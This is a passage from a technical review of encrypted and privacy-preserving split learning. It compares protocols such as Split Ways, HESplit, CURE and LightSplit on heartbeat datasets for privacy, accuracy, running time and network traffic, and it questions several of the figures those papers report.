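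TL++ does not hide the labels, and the orchestrator also sees the outputs it needs for the loss, so it can compute G. If it could also read the updated weights of a linear layer after each batch, it could recover the activations of small batches, as in Split Ways. The weight updates would therefore have to stay in shares as well.

Function secret sharing can compute ReLU. In *Split Happens*, Khan and colleagues use it for a U-shaped split in which two servers run several layers. The client adds a random mask to each activation and sends the masked value to both servers. If the activation is 3 and the mask is 1,000, both receive 1,003. Each server holds a key for one share of the function that subtracts the mask and applies ReLU, and neither key alone reveals the mask. One server might compute −412 and the other 415, which add up to the correct output, 3.

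Two servers that pooled their keys could find the mask and subtract it. Whoever generated the keys could do the same, so the client or a trusted third party must generate them. For linear layers, the servers use precomputed random numbers called Beaver triples, and the client also secret-shares the labels and the loss. Khan and colleagues assume a semi-honest attacker with similar data of its own.

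*Label Privacy in Split Learning for Large Models with Parameter-Efficient Training* (2024) uses a similar idea for gradients alone. If the input and the weights stay fixed, backpropagation is linear in the output gradient, even if the network is nonlinear. The client can therefore pick large random noise z, send G + z to one server and G − z to the other, and average the two results. With G = (−0.5, 0.5) and z = (40, −25), the servers get (39.5, −24.5) and (−40.5, 25.5). They return (39.5, −49) and (−40.5, 51), whose average is the correct GWᵀ, (−0.5, 1). A server that received both requests could average them to get G. Both servers need the network's input to run backpropagation, so the method protects only the labels.

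### Projecting the activations

LightSplit, a random projection method by Cihangiroglu and colleagues, needs neither encryption nor a second server, but the server can read the projected activations and their gradients.

Projecting cannot add information about the input, but it may leave much of it intact. Cihangiroglu and colleagues point out that the known privacy guarantees for random projections require added noise and a single release, whereas training releases new projections of the same samples in every epoch. They also cite a result that an attacker with a good generative model of the signals can recover one from a few measurements. The protection they measured therefore applies only to the attacks they tried, and a better attack could reduce it.

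LightSplit also trains the client's layers to give samples of the same class similar activations. This removes detail about individual samples, but it should make it easier for the server to sort them by class, which is a drawback in a U-shaped split, where the labels are supposed to be private.

### What each server can read

The next table compares the designs. All of the servers also see the sizes and timing of the messages.

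| Design | What a server can read | When the client must respond | What the client has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, labels only | The samples | Every batch | The server follows the protocol, and the samples do not give away the labels |
| CURE, encrypted samples | Settings only | Every batch | The server follows the protocol |
| HETAL | When training stops | Every epoch | The client software is honest |
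| FELID | The frozen weights | Not during training | The server trains correctly |
| Frery and colleagues | The frozen weights, and the scales if the client sends them | Several times per layer | The server follows the protocol |
| *Split Happens* | Masked activations and its own shares | Every batch | The two servers follow the protocol and do not collude |
| TL++, secure mode | Labels and outputs (orchestrator only) | Every batch | The two servers follow the protocol and do not collude |
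| LightSplit | Projected activations and their gradients | Every batch | No attacker does much better than those tested |

The table covers only the client's privacy. A company that fine-tunes a model as a service may also want to keep its adapter secret from the client. *VeilTune* (2026) examines three protocols in which the provider keeps the adapter and trains it without seeing the client's data. In each, the client receives predictions or intermediate values computed with the adapter, and these are enough to copy it. CURE has the same limitation, because its client decrypts the server's output for every batch. In Frery and colleagues' design, the server has no secret weights to protect, because its own weights are public and the adapter belongs to the client.

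## Accuracy, time and traffic compared with plaintext split training

On the MIT-BIH heartbeat data, encrypted split training takes roughly a thousand times as long as plaintext split training and sends thousands of times as much data. The smallest accuracy loss reported on this data is 2.65 percentage points, but much of that loss may have causes other than encryption.

### Results on the heartbeat data

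This table gives the results for the 256-activation network on MIT-BIH, with batches of four. Times and traffic are per epoch, and the ratios are relative to plaintext split training.

| Method | Test accuracy | Time | Time ratio | Traffic | Traffic ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local training, no split | 88.06% | 4.80 s | 0.56 | None | None |
| Plaintext split | 88.06% | 8.56 s | 1 | 33 MB | 1 |
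| Split Ways, most accurate setting | 85.41% | 14,946 s | 1,746 | 4.49 TB | 136,000 |
| HESplit | 83.49% | 8,101 s | 946 | 240 GB | 7,200 |

All of these runs were ten epochs long, which took about a minute and a half for the plaintext split, 22.5 hours for HESplit and 41.5 hours for Split Ways.

Nguyen and colleagues say HESplit is about 6 times faster than Split Ways and transfers almost 160 times less data. They compare it with the slowest Split Ways setting, which took 50,318 seconds and transferred 37.84 TB per epoch. Compared with the Split Ways setting in the table, HESplit is 1.8 times faster and transfers 19 times less data.

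The encrypted protocols would be even slower over a real network. Khan and colleagues ran the client and server on the same machine, where one epoch transferred 4.49 TB in 14,946 seconds, an average of 2.4 gigabits per second. Over a 1-gigabit connection, the transfer alone would take ten hours per epoch. HESplit's 240 GB would take 32 minutes.

Splitting has a small cost even without encryption. An epoch takes 78% longer than local training, not 43.9% longer as the paper has it. (The extra 3.76 seconds are 43.9% of the split time.)

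### Bits or bytes

The papers report traffic in "Mb", "Gb" and "Tb", which normally mean bits, but the plaintext figures show that these must be bytes. In one epoch, the client sends 13,245 × 256 activations and receives the same number of gradients. At four bytes per number, this comes to 27.1 MB. The outputs and their gradients add 0.5 MB, for a total of 27.7 MB. The reported figure is 33.06 Mb, which as megabits would be only 4.1 MB, too little for the activations alone.

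The remaining 5.4 MB is about 1,600 bytes per batch, or 400 bytes for each of the four messages, which is a plausible size for message headers. The same calculation leaves about 1,600 bytes per batch for the 512-activation network and for PTB-XL, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

### Results on PTB-XL

PTB-XL has longer recordings with 12 channels, and its network sends 2,000 activations per recording. These results are again per epoch, with a batch size of four except in the last row.

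| Method | Test accuracy | Time | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local training, no split | 67.68% | 10.56 s | None |
| Plaintext split | 67.68% | 15.55 s | 317 MB |
| Split Ways, N = 8,192 | 65.42% | 72,534 s | 115.64 TB |
| Split Ways, N = 4,096, primes of 40, 20 and 40 bits | 65.23% | 22,570 s | 18.77 TB |
| Split Ways, N = 2,048 | 65.33% | 7,605 s | 1.93 TB |
| HESplit | 58.71% | 100,061 s | 2.62 TB |
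| HESplit, batch size 32 | 59.36% | 12,370 s | 333 GB |

The smallest Split Ways setting is almost as accurate as the largest and nearly ten times faster, although it misses the 128-bit security limit by one bit. Khan and colleagues suggest that encryption noise matters little because the network is small and already inaccurate. HESplit loses nine points of accuracy here and is slower than Split Ways at this batch size, where ten epochs would take it more than 11 days.

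### Does encryption cause the accuracy loss?

The 2.65-point accuracy loss on MIT-BIH is the smallest across several parameter settings. This table gives the test accuracy for each. Batch encryption is the layout with one feature per ciphertext.

| N | Primes (bits) | Scale | 256 activations, no batch encryption | 256, batch encryption | 512, no batch encryption | 512, batch encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
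| Plaintext | | | 88.06% | 88.06% | 92.84% | 92.84% |
| 8,192 | 60, 40, 40, 60 | 2⁴⁰ | 85.31% | 81.22% | 81.40% | 81.46% |
| 8,192 | 40, 21, 21, 40 | 2²¹ | 80.63% | 84.36% | Not reported | 84.46% |
| 4,096 | 40, 20, 20 | 2²¹ | 85.41% | 79.00% | 81.38% | 84.69% |
| 4,096 | 40, 20, 40 | 2²⁰ | 80.78% | 80.79% | 80.12% | 81.65% |
| 2,048 | 18, 18, 18 | 2¹⁶ | 22.65% | 70.12% | 22.65% | 73.82% |

With the smallest ring excluded, four of the eight settings for the 256-activation network lost more than seven points of accuracy. The 22.65% results, which occurred with both networks, are exactly 3,000 correct answers out of 13,245. In those runs, the networks had probably learned nothing and were putting every heartbeat in the same class.

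The other results follow no clear pattern. Batch encryption changes only where the numbers are placed in the ciphertexts, yet it lowers accuracy by 6.4 points in one setting and raises it by 3.7 in another. Khan and colleagues say its effect needs further study. They report no repeated runs, so there is no direct measure of how much accuracy varies by chance.

At a scale of 2⁴⁰, the encryption error is around one billionth per slot by the earlier noise estimate, which is smaller than the rounding error of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The server's weights are in plaintext, so the noise does not build up in them. Encrypted training at this setting should therefore be about as accurate as the same training without encryption. The two accuracies reported at this setting for the 256-activation network are 85.31% and 81.22%. This four-point gap is too large to be sampling error, which is only about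 0.3 points for a test set of 13,245 heartbeats. It probably comes from differences between training runs or from a fault in the software.

Both results are also below 88.06%, and the encryption noise is too small to explain this either. A more likely cause is that the plaintext and encrypted runs used different optimizers. In the encrypted runs, the client used Adam and the server used plain gradient descent. Nguyen and colleagues used Adam on both sides for plaintext training and got the same 88.06% as Khan and colleagues.

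At a learning rate of 0.001, the choice between Adam and plain gradient descent makes a big difference to the server's layer. Adam scales each step by the typical size of recent gradients, so a weight with a steady gradient moves by about 0.001 per batch. With plain gradient descent and a gradient of 0.05, the weight moves by 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or 20 times less. After ten epochs of these smaller steps, the server's layer may not have finished learning.

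The comparison lacks a plaintext run with plain gradient descent on the server. This control would take about a minute and a half. Split Ways could also have used Adam in its encrypted runs, since its server receives the weight gradient in plaintext. Adam would be harder to use in HESplit because the server updates encrypted weights, and Adam's square root and division are hard to compute on encrypted values.

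The optimizer could also explain the wider network's results. With 512 activations, plaintext accuracy rises to 92.84%, but the best encrypted accuracy is 84.69%, 8.15 points lower. The two networks have similar encrypted accuracies, as would be expected if slow learning on the server limited both.

Encryption noise is a more plausible cause of accuracy loss in HESplit. By the earlier estimate, each refresh adds an error of roughly 0.001 to each weight. Over 33,000 batches, independent errors of that size would add up to about 0.001 × √33,000 = 0.18 per weight if training did not correct them. HESplit's 4.57-point loss could come from this noise, the optimizer or both.

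Encryption also reduced accuracy indirectly, because Khan and colleagues simplified the network to make encryption practical. The original network of Abuadbba and colleagues had a second linear layer and reached 98.9%. Removing that layer reduced accuracy to 92.84%, and halving the number of activations reduced it further to 88.06%. Together, these changes lowered accuracy by almost 11 percentage points, four times the loss reported for encryption itself.

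### CURE's accuracy figures

Kanpak and colleagues report much smaller losses for CURE. With two layers on the server, the results were:

| Network | Data | Plaintext accuracy | CURE accuracy | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network | MNIST digits | 94.74% | 93.86% | 0.88 |
| Larger fully connected network | MNIST digits | 97.25% | 97.19% | 0.06 |
| LeNet, a small convolutional network | MNIST digits | 98.95% | 98.76% | 0.19 |
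| Heartbeat network | PTB-XL | 62.83% | 62.78% | 0.05 |

These accuracies come from simulations. Kanpak and colleagues ran encrypted and plaintext training side by side for three epochs and measured an average difference of at most 0.0000004. They then trained the networks without encryption, adding noise of the measured size at each operation and replacing ReLU with a degree-3 polynomial. They say the simulated and fully encrypted runs were statistically indistinguishable.

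The method is reasonable, and noise this small should hardly affect training. The results mainly show that the polynomial works about as well as ReLU in these networks. They are weaker evidence about long encrypted runs, in which errors could build up in the weights or an input could leave the range where the polynomial is accurate. The PTB-XL baseline is nearly five points below the one Khan and colleagues reported, so the two papers' losses on that dataset are not directly comparable.

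For deeper networks there is only a noise estimate. In a simulated ResNet block, the standard deviation of the noise grew from 1 to 1.414, doubling its variance. Kanpak and colleagues did not train a complete ResNet.

### Why the traffic is so large

Most of HESplit's traffic comes from ciphertexts that are almost empty. With the smaller parameter set, a new ciphertext is 211 kB, because it has two polynomials of 8,192 coefficients, each 103 bits long. The client sends one ciphertext for each of the 256 features, or 54 MB per batch. Each ciphertext holds only four numbers, one for each heartbeat in the batch, so every activation takes up about 53 kB instead of 4 bytes in plaintext.

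The client would send the same 54 MB for any batch of up to 4,096 heartbeats. The measured traffic, which includes the server's replies and the weight refresh, also depends little on batch size:

| Batch size | Traffic per batch | Traffic per epoch | Time per epoch | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72 MB | 240 GB | 8,101 s | 83.49% |
| 8 | 73 MB | 122 GB | 4,781 s | 78.01% |
| 16 | 76 MB | 63 GB | 2,855 s | 74.77% |
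| 32 | 80 MB | 33 GB | 1,659 s | 73.79% |
| 64 | 89 MB | 18 GB | 987 s | 62.08% |

Each extra heartbeat adds only about 0.27 MB to a batch, slightly more than one ciphertext, so larger batches reduce total traffic. However, accuracy falls as batch size grows. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the extra noise from packing more values together, but the noise in a CKKS slot does not depend on how many other slots are in use. Another explanation is that a batch size of 64 gives only 2,070 weight updates in ten epochs, compared with 33,120 for a batch size of four, and the learning rate stayed the same. Plaintext runs with larger batches would show how much of the drop comes from having fewer updates, but the paper includes none. A client using larger batches could also raise the learning rate or train for more epochs.

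Sample packing would cut the client's upload to less than 1 MB per batch of four, in exchange for rotations on the server.

Split Ways' traffic of 1.36 GB per batch at its most accurate setting is harder to explain. Even if the client encrypted every activation separately, 1,024 ciphertexts of 61 kB would total only 63 MB. If the reported figure were in gigabits, it would equal 170 MB, which is still well above that total. Khan and colleagues captured all of the plaintext traffic but estimated the encrypted traffic from the first ten batches. The excess could come from inefficient software or a measurement error, so HESplit's figures are a better guide to the traffic that encryption itself requires.

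### CURE's speed claims

Kanpak and colleagues say that CURE is up to 210 times faster than earlier systems. This figure comes from a comparison with a 2019 system by Nandakumar and colleagues, which took about 667 hours per epoch to train a network on MNIST with everything encrypted. CURE took 3.17 hours, but it used 40 processor cores instead of 30 and encrypted only the first layer. With 30 cores and all layers encrypted, its reported time is 5.46 hours, which makes it 122 times faster.

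These epoch times do not match the times for single samples in the same paper. With one encrypted layer and 40 cores, a sample takes 1.476 seconds. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so an epoch should take

1.476 × 60,000 = 88,560 seconds, or 24.6 hours.

The next table repeats this calculation for other settings. The figures for 24 and 30 cores are based on the assumption that time is inversely proportional to the number of cores, which is close to what Kanpak and colleagues measured. Glyph is a 2020 system for encrypted training.

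| System | Encrypted layers | Cores | Printed hours per epoch | Hours calculated from single samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nandakumar and colleagues | All | 30 | 667 | |
| Glyph | All | 24 | 38.4 | |
| CURE | First | 40 | 3.17 | 24.6 |
| CURE | First | 30 | 4.56 | 33 |
| CURE | All | 40 | 3.79 | 32 |
| CURE | All | 30 | 5.46 | 43 |
| CURE | All | 24 | 6.83 | 54 |

If the single-sample times are right, CURE is about 16 times faster than the 2019 system with the same number of cores and full encryption, but slower than Glyph. Processing several samples together might explain the shorter printed times, but the paper does not describe this for the comparison. On PTB-XL, the single-sample time roughly agrees with the printed time, since 0.109 seconds for each of 21,837 recordings gives 0.66 hours and the printed time is 0.73 hours.

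Another figure looks wrong. For LeNet with five layers on the server, the reported time per sample rises from 6.5 seconds at N = 8,192 to 35,496 seconds at N = 65,536, an increase of more than five thousand times. A ring eight times larger should make each basic operation roughly ten times slower, so the second figure may be in milliseconds.

The claim that CURE is 3.8 times faster than Split Ways is based on Split Ways' slowest setting. With six cores each, CURE took 5.28 hours per epoch on PTB-XL and Split Ways took 20.15 hours. The Split Ways setting with N = 4,096 took 6.3 hours and was only 0.2 points less accurate. CURE is 1.2 times faster than that setting and 2.5 times slower than the smallest one. However, CURE protects much more because its server never receives a readable gradient, and matching Split Ways for speed while keeping the weights encrypted is a good result.

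### What the client gains

In the heartbeat example, the client gains nothing in speed. It can train the whole network by itself in 4.8 seconds per epoch, or 48 seconds in total, and no encrypted protocol can give it better privacy because it sends the server nothing.

The server does only about 2% of the multiplications in the forward pass. Its linear layer needs 1,280 per heartbeat, while the client's two convolution layers need about 55,000. To hand over the linear layer, the client has to encrypt the activations, which includes multiplying the two public-key polynomials by a random one. With HESplit's smaller parameter set, this step takes at least 2 × 8,192 × 4 = 65,536 multiplications per ciphertext. For the 256 ciphertexts in a batch, that is 16.8 million multiplications, compared with the 5,120 that the server saves the client.

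Outsourcing a layer can reduce the client's work when ciphertexts are full and the layer is wide. With 4,096 samples in a batch, the same 16.8 million multiplications come to 4,096 per sample, which is still more than the 1,280 saved. But if the layer had 1,000 outputs, the server would save the client 256,000 multiplications per sample. With the other steps of encryption and decryption included, the client might do about 100,000 itself, so it would do less work overall. Outsourcing therefore suits layers that do a lot of arithmetic for each number sent between client and server.

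Kanpak and colleagues measured the client's side of this trade-off on a MacBook Air. The table gives the client's computing time in seconds at N = 8,192, excluding the server's time, for different numbers of layers run by the server.

| Network | All layers on the client, no encryption | 2 layers on the server | 3 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 5.9 | Not reported | 5.6 | 2.4 |
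| LeNet | 23.0 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 8.0 |
| PTB-XL heartbeat network | 22.0 | 46.3 | 27.2 | 5.6 |

In their measurements, the heartbeat client starts to save time only when the server runs four layers, and it then needs 13.0 seconds. They nevertheless conclude that outsourcing helps these networks once the server runs two or three. With two layers on the server, the heartbeat client does more than twice as much work as it would training alone, and with three it still does more. The early layers produce many numbers for each sample, and the client has to decrypt them all.

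With five layers on the server, the client saves about 16 seconds. If those times cover one epoch, the client has to wait while the server computes for 2.63 hours on 40 cores. That could make sense for a client that cannot store the data or fit the model in memory, the case Kanpak and colleagues emphasize, but not for a hospital with an ordinary desktop computer and a small network.

Split learning was meant for clients with little computing power, and encryption burdens these clients most. Shabbir and colleagues warn that cryptographic defenses can be impractical for them. In their survey, Khan and Michalas rate homomorphic encryption "High" for computation, communication and accuracy, and list "Heavy Cost" as its limitation. Elkhatib and colleagues avoid the problem by training their network on GPUs without encryption and encrypting only the inputs to the finished model. This works if whoever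 trains the model is allowed to see the training data.

### Faster hardware

The measurements above come from ordinary processors, and encrypted arithmetic is getting faster. *TUTTI* (2026) reports CKKS bootstrapping in under 3 milliseconds on a CPU by parallelizing it. *High Throughput Meets Low Latency* (2026) implements functional bootstrapping on GPUs. This operation applies a chosen function to encrypted values while refreshing them, so it could replace the polynomial approximations of ReLU.

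Faster bootstrapping would most help systems that train several encrypted layers, such as CURE with deeper cuts and *ReBoot* (2025) with deep networks. The benefit depends on how many slots each bootstrap refreshes as well as how long it takes. Split Ways and HESplit would not benefit because they never bootstrap.

Those two protocols would need faster basic operations. If a GPU or a dedicated chip made all of HESplit's computation a thousand times faster, computing an epoch would take about 8 seconds, as in plaintext split training. But the client and server would still have to exchange 240 GB, which takes 192 seconds over a 10-gigabit connection, or 22 times as long as the plaintext epoch. An accelerator on the server would not help the client, which has to produce about 848,000 ciphertexts per epoch at a batch size of four. Sample packing would reduce that number to 13,245 without new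 hardware.
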